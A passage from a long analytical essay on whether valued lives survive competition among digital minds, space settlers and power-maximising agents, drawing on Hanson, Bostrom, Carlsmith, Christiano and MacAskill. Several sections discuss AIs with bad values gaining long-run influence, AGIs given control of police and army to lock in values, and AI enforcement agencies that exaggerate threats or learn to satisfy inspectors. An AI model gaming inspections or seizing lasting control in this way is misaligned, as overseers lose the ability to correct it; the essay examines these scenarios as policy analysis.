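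This is a good reason to expect variety among digital minds, but that variety wouldn't necessarily include anything we value. Plankton, for example, are diverse but have no values. Bostrom's first scenario is also compatible with thousands of different modules, all unconscious. This kind of selection would protect leisure only if taking time off became more profitable as it became rarer. Usually it wouldn't, because a mind that takes an hour off loses an hour's pay however many of its rivals do the same. Comedians might do well when there were few of them, but only while there was still demand for jokes.

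Copying could also reduce variety. A critic in the comments on Millidge's talk says that an AI that acquires more computer chips will use them to run more copies of itself. An upload could train one copy as a lawyer and another as an engineer, and so fill many niches itself, whereas a successful plankton can't turn some of its offspring into fish. But Hanson notes that copies of the same person think alike, which may be a handicap in creative trades.

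### Do owners have to compete?

Falling wages matter less to people who don't depend on them. In another exchange on Econlib, Caplan and Hanson agree that humans could live well above subsistence even if their labour became almost worthless, because they would own land, capital and large numbers of robots. An owner who keeps her property doesn't have to outcompete anyone. Suppose two owners start with equal wealth and earn 5% a year. One reinvests everything, while the other spends three-fifths of her income and reinvests the rest. After a century, the second owner is seven times as rich as she was at the start, but her share of their combined wealth has fallen from 50% to 5%.

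An em could retire in the same way by slowing down. In Alexander's example, it costs $100 a year to run an em at normal speed, or 10 cents at a thousandth of that speed. Savings of $10 earning 1% a year would pay for this indefinitely. But the em would experience only about one week every 20 years, and its bank, its computer and the laws protecting them would have to last the whole time.

Bostrom is less optimistic than Caplan about the owners. In his later book *Superintelligence*, quoted in the discussion post *Superintelligence 18*, he says that most humans might be very poor and live on savings or state subsidies. Secure property doesn't help people who start with no savings, and even savers could struggle to afford food if digital minds bid up the price of farmland. Someone who owned some farmland would be safer than someone who owned only cash.

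Owners would also need the competitors to respect the law. Hanson thinks they would, and compares humans among ems to retired people, whom workers rarely rob or kill. In 1994 he argued that short people don't unite to murder tall people, partly because another group might be next. But he also noted that violence is more common between groups that live apart, so he wanted uploads and humans to share institutions. Humans would be slow, few and easy to tell from software, so the competitors could be tempted to deny them the law's protection. The competitors might also object on moral grounds. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) consider minds whose claims to resources could be much stronger than any human's.

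Even perfectly secure property rights wouldn't stop owners' values from changing. Bostrom points out that eudaemonic agents might gradually come to prefer growth, or create successors that do. If they copied themselves daily, and one in 1,000 changed in each generation and none changed back, half would have changed within two years. Property law also covers only what somebody already owns, and the agents that grow fastest would probably be the first to reach unclaimed resources in space.

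## A race to settle space

Nobody owns the stars, and a claim to a distant one would be hard to enforce, so each would probably go to whoever arrived first. In *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, Hanson (1998) worked out which settlers would win under those conditions and how they would have to behave.

In Hanson's model, settlers send out craft he calls seeds. A seed that lands at an "oasis", such as a star, grows into a colony, which later launches more seeds. Many seeds break down on the way or hit dust. Hanson assumes that colonies want different things, that each can act on its own wishes, and that this continues long enough for selection to determine which colonies are at the front.

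### Why the front belongs to the hasty

A colony has to decide how long to grow before it launches. Suppose every flight covers 10 light years at half the speed of light, which takes 20 years, and only one seed in 1,000 survives. Suppose the number of seeds a colony can launch doubles with every ten years it waits.

| Years of waiting | Seeds launched | Seeds that survive | Light years gained per century |
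|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 512 | 0.5 | 9.1 |
| 100 | 1,024 | 1 | 8.3 |
| 200 | about a million | about 1,000 | 4.5 |

Colonies that wait 200 years have by far the most offspring, but they arrive late. Colonies that wait 90 years advance fastest, but their numbers halve in each generation until they die out. The colonies at the front are therefore those that launch as soon as they can expect one surviving seed. Hanson proves a general version of this. If more than one seed per colony survived at the front, some colonies could launch a little earlier, keep up their numbers and pull ahead.

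Selection at the front also favours putting more resources into each seed. If the danger is the same in every light year, shielding that halved it would raise a seed's chance of survival from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 32, so it would be worthwhile even if each seed then took 30 times the resources to build. Resources a colony spends on comfort or art can't go into seeds. In *The Great Filter*, Hanson writes that settlers who travel too slowly, linger too long or choose not to replicate end up outnumbered.

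The fastest settlers would ignore resources that allow only slow growth, and anyone left behind at an oasis would hurry to catch up with the front. Hanson concludes that a long-settled region might therefore look much like our own surroundings, with lone stars like the Sun amid vast untouched resources.

In a mailing-list reply from March 1998, Hanson doubted that the settlers could agree on rules and punish anyone who broke them. He argued that settlers at the front already move at the fastest speed they can sustain, so the effort needed to catch someone who gets ahead grows roughly exponentially with that person's lead.

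However, the model needs many generations. *Space races*, a paper from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, points out that Hanson's settlers make short hops, which gives selection many chances to act. Crossing the Milky Way in 10-light-year hops would take about 10,000 generations, ample for even a 1% advantage to spread. If settlers flew straight to their destinations, they might need only a few generations, and selection would have little chance to change what they wanted. Someone could still deliberately design a very fast settler.

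### Races that everyone regrets

Hanson (2008) says the mix of settlers will also depend on how strongly our descendants coordinate, with some stripping their surroundings as fast as possible and others trying to disturb them as little as possible. In a July 2025 talk, *Can goodness compete?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues that coordination would solve one problem with such a race but not another, and that people often confuse the two.

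Suppose two civilisations are competing for 100 galaxies. If both race, each gets 50 but burns 20 of them to go faster. If both go slowly, each still gets 50 but burns only 5. Each would rather have 45 usable galaxies than 30, so both would agree to slow down if they trusted each other to do so. Carlsmith calls this a negative-sum dynamic, and says an arms race can work the same way. He is fairly hopeful about such cases, because nobody wants the waste and better technology may make promises more credible.

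One civilisation could instead be a power-maximising agent, which wants growth and resources for their own sake. Carlsmith calls such agents "locusts", a word he came to regret during the talk. This agent has no use for the 15 galaxies that a slower race would save it, because it would burn them to grow faster anyway. It might accept extra galaxies as a bribe, but then its rival would end up with a smaller share because of the deal instead of the race.

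Setting a good example wouldn't help either, because a cooperator loses to someone who always defects. Carlsmith thinks Scott Alexander's essay on Moloch doesn't distinguish this conflict, in which one side wants the race, from races that everyone would like to stop.

### Copying a rival's strategy

Wanting growth for its own sake would be less of a threat if it gave no advantage. An agent that wants to make paperclips and one that wants people to be happy both need energy, computers and protection first. The agent that wants people to be happy can do everything the other does until the competition is over, and then use the resources it has gained to make people happy.

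The AI researcher Paul Christiano gave this idea its usual name in *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019). The assumption is that whatever an AI with bad values could do to influence the long-run future, a group of people with similar resources could do something analogous and gain about as much influence. If people controlled 99% of the world's resources and such an AI controlled 1%, the people could divide into 99 groups that each copied the AI's strategy, and could expect to keep about 99% of the influence.

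Christiano meant this as an assumption to use in other arguments, and the discussion below his essay shows how it might fail. One difficulty is that people also care about things besides the distant future. Suppose humans control 90% of resources but invest only a third of that in long-term influence, while AIs invest all of their 10%. The AIs then make a quarter of the long-term investment. Christiano describes this as a one-time advantage for the AIs. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who often writes about AI safety, replies that even a one-time loss could deprive us of much of the universe's potential value.

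Dai also doubts that people could copy a strategy too subtle for them to understand. If their AI obeys them when they are mistaken, it will do worse than an AI that pursues its own goals without interference. Christiano answers that people could tell their AI to gain influence they can use later and to keep them in control. This works only if the AI is better than they are at judging what would keep them in control.

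Carlsmith adds several ways good values could be a handicap. An agent that refuses to lie, cheat or steal can't use those tactics when a rival does. The best way to win may also involve suffering or tyranny, which a good agent would count as a loss in itself. Liberal societies have done well for about a century, but Carlsmith considers that a small sample of the political systems that might someday compete.

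Good agents may also have to protect biological humans, who are fragile and can't move out of danger as easily as software can. A rival with nobody to protect could use the resources this takes for growth. An agent that wants its values to last has to check each successor before handing over control. A rival that doesn't care what its successors value could skip these checks, saving more resources, and start copying right away.

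Some values may be easier to persuade people of than others. Caution is a disadvantage too, because an agent that never considers whether its plan causes suffering can act sooner, even if it would have rejected the plan on reflection. A commenter on the talk worries particularly about a race to launch the first probes, since the winners might be those who spent the least time deciding what to do with the universe.

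Agents with bad values can have these handicaps too. A cruel agent might have rules of its own or something fragile to protect. Carlsmith admits that he can choose whichever rival makes the assumption fail, and that real competition may never produce that rival. But an agent can gain an advantage without being a pure power-maximiser. Someone who first wanted power as a means to something else may seek it more single-mindedly once they start to want it for its own sake. Selection could then favour each small step in that direction.

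### Spreading first and enjoying it later

The researcher Carl Shulman argued in 2012 that settlers who want to create happy lives would expand almost exactly as fast as those who want only to spread, because they could wait to create those lives until they had reached the most distant galaxies available.

Each craft would need to carry an AI, star maps and a huge library of designs anyway. Shulman suggests that an instruction to create good lives later might add a billionth to this data. The data would be a small part of the craft, so the extra load might slow it by only a trillionth. After 10 billion light years, it would be a hundredth of a light year behind a craft without the instruction.

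The instruction would also be hard to lose, because computers can compare copies and correct errors far more reliably than cells can. Selection would have only a limited time to act. The expansion of the universe carries distant galaxies away from us, so settlers can reach only those within some billions of light years.

Patient settlers would still burn resources wherever this made them noticeably faster, since they would gain more territory than they used up. But burning makes sense only while there is somewhere further to go. If galaxies are evenly spread, settlers who burned everything they passed for the first nine-tenths of the distance would still have 27% of the galaxies left, because volume grows with the cube of distance.

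Hanson accepted that this could work for settlers who control a large part of the early frontier, if they wait to use an oasis until it is too far behind the frontier to matter. He added that this would take a lot of foresight and self-control. Shulman replied that it is easier to program self-control into a probe than to find a human who has it.

Shulman's argument is strong, but the figure of a trillionth covers only the handicap of carrying instructions, and Carlsmith's other handicaps could be far larger. If a society debated its values for a century before launching probes, rivals travelling at half the speed of light would be 50 light years ahead, 5,000 times the gap in Shulman's example. To avoid that delay, the society would have to launch first and debate afterwards, and its probes would have to obey instructions sent after them.

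### What a 1% difference in speed does

Suppose settlers A and B leave the same place on the same day, B travels at 99% of A's speed, and each star belongs to whoever reaches it first. A reaches every star first, even those near home where its lead is small, so B gets nothing. If the most distant stars are a billion years' journey away, B would have to leave about ten million years before A to reach them first.

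If A and B instead start 10 light years apart, B reaches the stars on its own side first, and A has to travel about 1,000 light years to overtake it. If B were slower by only a trillionth, A would have to travel about ten trillion light years, much further than anyone can. Shulman's patient settlers would therefore keep nearly all of their side.

Being able to defend stars doesn't help B if both leave from the same place, because B never gets any. But A might gain its advantage later, for example if power-maximising agents appear only after settlement is well under way. Suppose that A and B at first expand equally fast and share the territory equally, but A then becomes faster and takes everything still unclaimed.

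| Territory settled before A becomes faster | B's final share if A can seize B's territory | B's final share if B can defend it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% |
| 20% | 0% | 10% |
| 80% | 0% | 40% |

The podcast host Robert Wiblin argues that whoever settles a galaxy first is likely to keep it, which makes humanity's choices in the near future unusually important. In the example, those with good values keep a large share of the territory only if they settle most of it before faster rivals appear and can then defend it.

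### Does defence win in space?

Beren Millidge thinks defenders mostly have the advantage in space warfare. In *Space Warfare Seems Mostly Defense Dominant*, he considers wars between civilisations that each control whole galaxies. If both sides are equally capable and equally wary, he expects the attacker to need far more mass and energy than the defender. He warns that he is not a physicist and could easily be wrong about details.

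Millidge considers three kinds of weapon. Lasers give no warning, but their beams can't change course during a journey of millions of years, so they are useful mainly against targets whose positions are predictable. Projectiles travelling near the speed of light can correct their course on the way, but they can only destroy their targets. An attacker that wants to take a galaxy and use it has to send the third kind, ships that can stop when they arrive.

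Attackers need a lot of fuel to stop at their destination, whereas defenders are already there and need none. Marginal Revolution's *Is space warfare offense-dominant or defense-dominant?* (2026) reprints Millidge's explanation that the attacking ships can't count on finding anything at their destination to slow them down. They have to carry fuel for braking, and the attacker has to accelerate that fuel too. If a ship is travelling at half the speed of light and its engine expels exhaust at a tenth of the speed of light, it must carry 242 tonnes of braking fuel for every tonne that arrives.

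Millidge still thinks that an attacker could cripple a careless defender, and that a war might last millions or even billions of years and leave both sides poorer. He therefore considers such wars irrational, but this is less reassuring if one side is a power-maximising agent. Carlsmith points out that such agents might be glad to build weapons, so their rivals couldn't negotiate an end to an arms race. He is surprised by how confident other people are that defence wins.

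A commenter on Carlsmith's talk puts the chance at about 80%, and therefore estimates that leaving power-maximising agents completely unchecked would lose about 20% of the future's expected value. The commenter argues that things in space are far apart, so whoever gets somewhere first can defend it with few resources unless an attacker uses far more. But the commenter also takes seriously the counterargument that the most efficient large structures may be too big to dodge incoming weapons, in which case a civilisation would have to build less efficient ones to be safe.

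The 80% is one person's judgement, not the result of a model. It also concerns whether settlers can keep what they reach first. A slower settler can lose nearly everything without losing a battle, as B's case shows, so the loss could be much more than 20% if power-maximising agents have a real advantage in speed.

Some weapons might be impossible to defend against. Vacuum decay is a hypothetical change in empty space that would spread at close to the speed of light and destroy everything in its path. The same commenter thinks there may be a 40% chance that someone could cause it deliberately. If so, an agent with few resources could destroy far more than it could conquer.

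In *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future* (2025), Jordan Stone argues that this danger grows as people spread out. Suppose 1,000 independent star systems each have a one in a million chance per century of setting off a disaster that destroys the galaxy. The combined chance is about 0.1% per century, or 63% over 100,000 years. Settling more stars protects people against local disasters, but it creates more places where a disaster that spreads can begin.

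### What a world of power-maximisers might contain

Carlsmith thinks that even if power-maximising agents won, their world might contain more of value than it first seems. They would have to build spaceships and outwit one another, so they would keep learning and inventing. An audience member objected that a simple replicator, such as a plague that consumes each galaxy it reaches, might do better than anything intelligent. Carlsmith accepts that this could happen, but expects rivals that can solve new problems to have an advantage eventually.

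If consciousness comes with any mind that can reflect on itself, the winners would be conscious too. They might feel some pleasure when they got what they wanted, though Carlsmith is less confident of this. Some people hope that beauty would survive because well-designed things, such as gazelles, are often beautiful. Carlsmith replies that missiles aren't very beautiful, and factories are only a little more so. Cooperation might survive among equals because it is useful to them, but as in Millidge's AI societies, the strong would have no such reason to be kind to the weak.

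Such a world might at least be less monotonous than a universe of paperclips. Like Millidge's plankton, power-maximising agents would keep adapting to one another, so many different strategies might survive.

All these hopes depend on a link between what is good and what helps an agent grow. The link would have to be strong, because intense selection for one thing tends to remove whatever is only loosely connected with it. A farmer who breeds cows only for their milk won't keep them gentle unless gentle cows give more milk. Another member of the audience suggested that the winners might have valuable qualities that nobody has thought of yet. Carlsmith thinks this is possible, but sees little reason to expect any particular good thing to arise by accident.

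He suggests that people might feel about such a world roughly as they feel about nature now, which some love and others find full of suffering. It would still have wars. He thinks the risk of it being really bad is high enough that people shouldn't simply let it happen, but he is also frightened by the powers they would need to prevent it.

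## An AI-enforced order that limits competition

Carlsmith thinks the best futures would need strong limits on competition, even though he fears what people might do with the power to impose them. Bostrom reached a similar conclusion in 2004. He argued that if competition leads by default to a world without consciousness or fun, there are only two remedies. People could prevent the emergence of minds that would outcompete eudaemonic agents, or change what society rewards so that eudaemonic agents do best.

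Bostrom argues that winning the competition doesn't mean the winner deserved to. A plague that killed every mammal would have proved fitter than the mammals, but its victory wouldn't be a good thing.

### Preventing dangerous minds from arising

An advanced society could probably stop accidental changes. Software could check that a copy of an upload matches the original before running it. Even biological parents could screen embryos for new mutations, or clone themselves to avoid mixing their genes.

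But new kinds of mind can appear without any copying error. Two mental modules that are harmless apart may behave unexpectedly when someone connects them. People also change as they grow up, improve their abilities and hear new ideas. A society might have to ban personal experiments and social reform to prevent all of this. Bostrom thinks such a "fossilized world" would be undesirable in itself.

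Prevention would also come too late. Some people alive today would happily make many copies of themselves and give up leisure if it helped them spread, and Bostrom sees no practical and ethical way to remove them from the population. Making such minds rarer would only delay the result. If one mind in 1,000 is like this and has a 10% advantage, such minds make up half the population after about 72 generations. If only one in a million is, it takes about 145 generations, so making them 1,000 times rarer only doubles the time.

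Bostrom therefore treats prevention as a supporting measure. A law against building powerful AI systems with goals hostile to human values might still be worth having, because the harm is clear and the law would have few downsides.

### Changing what society rewards

Bostrom's other remedy lets competition continue but changes who wins. He denies that this would mean helping the weak. Laws and customs already affect which people, firms and ideas spread, so they partly determine who counts as strong.

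The crudest method would be to ban minds from outsourcing their thinking to rented modules. Bostrom prefers to tax outsourcing and subsidise eudaemonic minds. Suppose a mind that outsources earns £110 a year, a eudaemonic mind earns £100, and each spends its income on copying itself. If there are equal numbers of both, a £5 tax on each outsourcer pays for a £5 subsidy to each eudaemonic mind. Each mind then has £105, so both kinds multiply at the same rate. A ban would also equalise their incomes, but at £100. If the tax were higher than £5, eudaemonic minds would multiply faster than outsourcers.

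The tax needn't fall on every mind or machine that lacks eudaemonic values, because many would be useful. If unconscious robots raised total wealth from 100 units to 1,000 while eudaemonic agents' share fell from half to a fifth, those agents' wealth would still rise from 50 units to 200. Bostrom wants to restrain only competitors that would reduce the total wealth available to eudaemonic agents.

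Even if people who value eudaemonic lives can afford to support them, Bostrom worries that this support could fail because of theft, gradual changes in what people want, or everyone waiting for someone else to pay. To illustrate the last problem, suppose a million people would each give £100 to know that such lives will continue, and each £10 donation raises the chance of that by one in a million. A donation is then worth £100 to the million people together, but only a hundredth of a penny to the donor. Nobody donates, even though requiring everyone to contribute £10 would leave them all better off.

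### Why it might take a single world power

A country that taxed its most productive minds would probably grow more slowly than one that didn't. If two economies start equal and grow by 2% and 3% a year, the slower one has 27% of their combined output after a century and less than 1% after 500 years. The tax would protect eudaemonic minds at home, but selection would act between the countries instead. Bostrom adds that a government might foresee this and drop the tax long before its country fell behind.

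Bostrom concludes that only a singleton could control evolution. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines this as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. The agency must be able to prevent internal and external threats to its supremacy and to control the major features of its territory, including taxation. With no outside rivals, a singleton could adopt policies that reduce economic output without being outcompeted.

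A world government could be a singleton, but so could a very powerful AI, a stable alliance, or a moral code that everyone enforces. If people who follow a code treat one another better than they treat outsiders, outsiders have a reason to join, and eventually everyone may follow it. A singleton could contain many societies with different aims. It might do little more than keep the peace and enforce a few rules.

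Such an order could form through war. Competing minds might make shifting alliances, and some eudaemonic agents might end up on the winning side. If the allies could bind themselves permanently, perhaps by letting others inspect and adjust their motives, those agents would be safe. Bostrom considers this a wasteful and risky way to reach a result that people could have agreed on beforehand.

Settlers in space would be harder to govern, because orders could take thousands of years to reach them. Bostrom suggests giving every settler a basic desire to obey the singleton's laws and to pass that desire on. The singleton could also wait to expand until it knew how to do this reliably.

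### How AI could make an order last

Rulers have tried to make their laws permanent, but they died, their successors disagreed with them, and the documents they left were open to interpretation. *AGI and Lock-in*, a 2022 paper by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could do nearly all human work, might remove these obstacles.

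William MacAskill's essay *Persistent Path-Dependence* (Forethought, 2025) summarises the method. A dominant government would write a constitution and train an AGI to understand and enforce it. It would give the AGI control of the police and army, or build military robots that obey the constitution and defer to the AGI in disputes. It would store copies of the AGI in several places and later reload the original to check whether newer versions still had the same goals. MacAskill, a philosopher, compares this to asking the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton what the American constitution means, instead of leaving it to the Supreme Court.

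Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman define value lock-in as a fall in uncertainty about which values powerful people and AIs will hold. Before lock-in, they might come to hold many different values. Afterwards, they all hold values from a much smaller set and are very unlikely to adopt any others. Laws and leaders can still change, as long as the values stay within that set.

Storing the AGI accurately is the easiest part. Suppose there are three copies of a file, and each has a chance p of containing an error at a given digit. A computer compares the copies and keeps whatever the majority say. It gets a binary digit wrong only if at least two copies are wrong there, and the chance of that is

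3p²(1 − p) + p³ ≈ 3p²

when p is small. If p is one in 1,000, the chance falls to about three in a million.

Keeping more copies helps much more. For example, a file might have a billion bits, each with a one in a million chance of changing each year, and a computer might compare and repair the copies once a year.

| Copies | Expected errors after the vote |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 a year |
| 3 | 1 every 330 years |
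| 5 | 1 every 100 million years |

The calculation assumes that errors in different copies are independent. If a single faulty program or saboteur changes the same digit in most of the copies, the majority vote will give the wrong digit.

Engineers can also use the original to stop small changes from adding up. If each generation of AI is built from the last and its values shift by one step in a random direction, the values will typically be about ten steps from the original after 100 generations. If the engineers start from the original every time, the values are never more than one step away.

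AI could also remove the problem of succession. MacAskill imagines Stalin uploading his mind, or training an AI to imitate it closely, and filling the government, police and army with copies. The copies would not age, and none would bring a new generation's ideas. Rulers who preferred successors who weren't copies could design people or AIs to share their values. They might then need no secret police, because their subjects would sincerely support them.

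A regime wouldn't need all of these powers at the start. Suppose its leaders have a 10% chance of losing power in the first ten years and use that time to prepare for the next 20, when the risk is 5%. They then prepare for the next 40, when it is 2.5%. If this pattern continues, their chance of keeping power forever is about 81%. If the risk stayed at 10% in every period, they would be sure to lose power eventually. MacAskill calls the point at which each period of control secures a longer one "lock-in escape velocity".

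All this depends on engineers being able to give an AGI the goals they intend. If they get the goals slightly wrong, the copies will preserve the mistake just as accurately.

### What accurate copying can't protect

A perfect copy of an AI's weights preserves its values only until the copy starts to learn. An AGI that enforces a constitution for thousands of years will face situations its makers never imagined, and learning about them may change how it understands its goals. An unchanged copy of the original AGI can act as a judge, but it won't know about these new situations. If James Madison came back today, for example, he could explain what he meant by a free press, but he would have to learn what a social network is before ruling on one. The more he learned about the modern world, the less certain we could be that his thinking hadn't changed.

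New combinations of parts cause similar trouble. Engineers might connect a faithfully copied AI to a better memory or a new planning system, and the result might behave in ways that neither part did alone. Error correction can't detect this, because every digit in both parts is correct. Bostrom suggests a "safety pact", in which someone who plans to modify their own mind gives trusted others the power to reverse the change. An upload could appoint an unmodified copy of itself. The copy would catch changes that the earlier self recognises as bad, but it could also block improvements that only the later self can appreciate.

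Rivals could also appear inside the system. An enforcement agency that exaggerates threats may get a larger budget than one that reports honestly, and so make more copies of its AIs. Selection would then favour exaggeration even if every copy was exact. Regular inspections might help, but they are a selection test like the one Ofria's programs evolved to pass, so the agencies that expand could be those best at satisfying inspectors. A singleton would therefore have to control competition among its own enforcement agencies as well as among its citizens.

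MacAskill counts designed successors and control over one's own mind as sources of stability. A reader of the post *Is there anything we can do to make the longterm future go better other than preventing the risk of extinction?* objects that both would work more like faster evolution, since any who fixed their values forever would lose to others who could still change. This objection is strong in a world with many competing powers. A singleton might prevent those who can change from competing, but only if it notices and restrains them in time.

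### Three ways to avoid an evolutionary future

Assadi doesn't assume that escape requires a world government. He argues that any one of three conditions might be enough:

- A world government could ban practices that give an advantage but lead somewhere people don't want to go.
- Strong coordination could let separate powers agree to avoid those practices.
- A strong defensive advantage could let communities ignore their competitors, because nobody could conquer them.

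None of them guarantees a chosen future. A world government might choose badly, or change nothing.

There has never been a world government, but uneven growth might create one. Assadi notes that the industrial revolution raised Britain's share of the world economy from about 1% to about 15%. A similar acceleration could raise a country's share from 15% today to perhaps 95%. Governments might also hand over power gradually, or a new ideology might unite them. Someone in the year 600 who wondered whether one state would rule the Middle East and North Africa might have considered the Persian and Byzantine empires but not foreseen the rise of Islam. A world government would also have to last, and even one that collapsed after a million years would have ruled for only a small part of the time that the Earth can support life.

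Coordination can work without a ruler. In the 1970s, fishers in Alanya, Turkey, limited the number of licences and divided the sea into numbered spots. They drew lots for starting places and moved along one spot each day, so everyone had a turn at the best ones, and they enforced the rules themselves. Governments likewise agreed to limit CFCs, the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer. But the fishers could see one another's boats, and it may be much harder to see what someone is training an AI to do.

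### Why rivals can't simply make a deal

Assadi draws on theories of war to explain why agreements fail even when both sides would gain from them. Suppose two countries, A and B, dispute 100 units of land. Both know that A has a 60% chance of winning a war, and that each would lose the equivalent of 10 units by fighting. A can expect 50 units from war and B can expect 30, so both would do better to divide the land 60 to 40.

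But the extra land might make A stronger. If its chance of winning rose to 75%, it could demand 75 units. B would end up with 25, less than the 30 it can expect from fighting now. If B foresees this and A can't make a binding promise not to demand more, they may fight even though both fully understand the situation. Competing AI developers could have the same problem if an agreement to slow down helped one of them get ahead later.

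One solution is for both sides to deposit money with someone they trust. If one side would gain 10 by cheating but has an 80% chance of being caught and losing a deposit of 15, cheating would cost it 12 on average, more than it would gain. This works for treaties only if the holder of the money is safe from both countries. Rivals might instead jointly build "treaty bots" that would enforce an agreement automatically.

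They would still have to trust the design. Assadi describes a 2015 contest that asked programmers to write nuclear weapons inspection software that looked trustworthy but could give false results. The winning program could report a weapon where there was only a tiny amount of nuclear material. In a real inspection, a country could have used it to get credit for destroying weapons it still had.

Assadi is unconvinced by the prediction that AGIs will cooperate easily by showing one another their code, since an AI built like today's neural networks might understand its own workings no better than we understand our brains. Better technology could help with deception as much as with honesty.

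Agreement would be easier if the parties came to want the same things. Assadi considers several reasons this might happen, one of which is that rich people have less to gain from taking more. If each doubling of income above subsistence improves a person's life by the same amount, someone at twice subsistence would accept a risk of up to 50% of falling to subsistence for a chance to double their income. Someone at 1,024 times subsistence has ten doublings to lose, and would accept a risk of only about 9% for a chance to double theirs. Prosperity could therefore make people less willing to gamble on conflict. But this depends on human psychology, and would not apply to a power-maximising agent, which would always want more.

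Moral disagreements might also shrink. Some are really disagreements about facts, such as which policies reduce poverty, and better research could settle those. If there are objective moral truths, people might discover them as they discover truths of physics, though Street's dilemma gives us reason to doubt this. Even if there aren't, careful reflection might lead most people to similar values, but Street's lion-like people are a reason to doubt that too. If values did converge, Bostrom would count the result as a kind of singleton.

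Defence might make agreement unnecessary. Before ocean-going ships, foragers on remote islands such as the Andamans could keep their way of life because farmers couldn't reach them. Assadi thinks distances in outer space might eventually protect people in the same way, but they would have to survive the competition until then.

### How likely is an evolutionary future?

If an evolutionary future is certain when all three conditions fail, then its probability is at least the probability that they all fail:

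P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination) × P(no strong defensive advantage)

The second probability assumes no world government, and the third assumes neither a world government nor strong coordination. Assadi gives no figures, so those below are illustrative.

| | No world government | No strong coordination | No strong defensive advantage | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
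| Optimist | 30% | 30% | 30% | 2.7% |
| Undecided | 50% | 50% | 50% | 12.5% |
| Pessimist | 80% | 70% | 60% | 33.6% |

These figures leave out the chance that humanity dies out, or loses control to AI, before competition can run its course. If that chance is 20%, the undecided person's lower bound falls from 12.5% to 10%.

Assadi concludes that someone would need very confident beliefs to dismiss the possibility. That is slightly too strong, because someone who is 80% sure of each of the three conditions gets a lower bound of only 0.8% by treating them as independent. But they are not independent. If distrust prevents a world government, it will probably prevent other kinds of coordination too. Someone who puts the chance of no world government at 20%, and the chance of each later failure at 50% given the earlier ones, gets a lower bound of 5%.

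The calculation also assumes that uncontrolled competition would produce a world almost nobody would have chosen. If it produced a world most people would have wanted, that wouldn't be an evolutionary future in Assadi's sense.

### Is control worse than competition?

Hanson would rather accept the change. He is grateful that evolution produced creatures who often get what they want, and he expects it to keep changing his descendants' values. They may communicate by text and mostly lose interest in music, and he doesn't find that prospect terrible. He points out that competition has acted on life for four billion years without destroying everything valuable, and he thinks it is the only dependable cure for the decay of large systems. A world government might decay, or stop people from settling space because it couldn't control them there.

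The long record is less reassuring than it sounds, because animals can't rent abilities from one another or copy their adult minds, so evolution could not have removed consciousness in the way Bostrom describes. Hanson's example, that our descendants may not care for music, is also mild. We can accept that loss and still object to a future in which nobody enjoys anything.

Carlsmith takes that danger seriously enough to want limits on competition, especially on creating power-maximising agents. Depending on the threat, limits might extend to weapons, reproduction or settling space. But he compares such control to the Greek myth in which Cronus eats his children so they can't overthrow him. Even if those in control weren't cruel, they might be incompetent or prevent people from exploring and learning.

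Bostrom recognises this danger. When one country adopts a ruinous policy, its people can leave, copy a better neighbour or lose power to it. Under a bad singleton, there would be no other country to move to, copy or lose power to. Suppose each government has a 20% chance of becoming tyrannical. With ten independent governments, the chance that all of them become tyrannical is about one in ten million. With a single world government, the chance is 20%, and if it did become tyrannical, no free country would remain to help.

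A tyranny might also last longer than any in the past. Assadi quotes the economist Bryan Caplan, who argued that a global totalitarian state could stagnate safely because it had no rivals to keep up with. Stagnation might even help it survive, since forbidding all change is easier than working out which changes are dangerous. According to Forethought, people who fight their way to supreme power are more likely than average to be sadistic or psychopathic.

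Even a well-intentioned order could hinder moral progress. MacAskill suggests that such progress may depend partly on new generations growing up without their elders' certainties. An order that designs every new mind to agree with it would remove that source of correction. If the rulers of 1700 had been able to do this, they might have made slavery permanent and designed the slaves' descendants to approve of it. Their approval would be no better evidence of free choice than that of ems whom investors copied for their love of work.

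An order that enforced only a few rules would be safer, because its founders would have fewer chances to make a permanent mistake. It could prohibit power-maximising agents, protect property and let societies differ in everything else. But MacAskill warns that a minimal agreement could gradually lead to a much more complete lock-in. Rulers may also easily come to believe that they need a little more power to prevent a disaster.

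Assadi thinks coordination between countries may be a more promising goal than a world government. This seems right, because separate governments could still learn from one another and resist a tyrant. But an agreement between governments is easier to break, so it may fail to restrain the competitors it targets.

### Meeting other civilisations

Even a successful singleton might eventually meet aliens. Bostrom notes that a government of the whole Earth isn't a singleton if alien civilisations are within reach, and Assadi accepts that the problem of competition could return at every such meeting. If the aliens were power-maximising agents, a civilisation that had spent its time on art and friendship might be at a disadvantage.

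Nobody knows whether there are alien civilisations for us to meet. Hanson expects an expanding human civilisation to meet others in roughly a billion years, while Carlsmith guesses that life is so rare that we may never encounter any.

A small handicap would matter much less between distant competitors than between neighbours. Suppose humans and aliens start a billion light years apart and spread at nearly the speed of light. Humans who were 1% slower would still reach the stars on their own side first, like the settlers who started 10 light years apart. If humans were equally fast but spent ten million years thinking before they left, the meeting point would move about five million light years closer to Earth, only 1% of the distance from Earth to the midpoint.

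A singleton could therefore spend a long time debating its values, provided that it could defend its territory afterwards, but it couldn't safely stop improving its technology. If attackers have the advantage in space, a civilisation that suppressed all internal competition might be poorly prepared for the first rival it met from outside.

### Current attempts at coordination on AI

Existing arrangements are far from meeting any of Assadi's conditions. Several leading AI developers, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI, have published policies on how they will handle dangerous abilities in their models. These policies are voluntary, and each company can rewrite its own. They do little to solve the commitment problem, because a company that breaks its promise loses no deposit. Each policy applies only to the company that wrote it, so a careful developer has no assurance that its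 rivals will be careful too.

American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss the risks of AI. Such talks come closer to coordination between great powers, but they don't limit what either country may build.

A more ambitious proposal came in late 2025, when tens of thousands of people signed a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely. In January 2026 Forethought published papers on world government and on a global convention to govern rapid AI progress. No government has the power to impose such a plan on all the others.

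Countries also lack any defensive advantage that would let them ignore competition. Nuclear weapons may protect a state from invasion, but they don't stop its companies from losing customers to foreign rivals that hand more decisions to AI.
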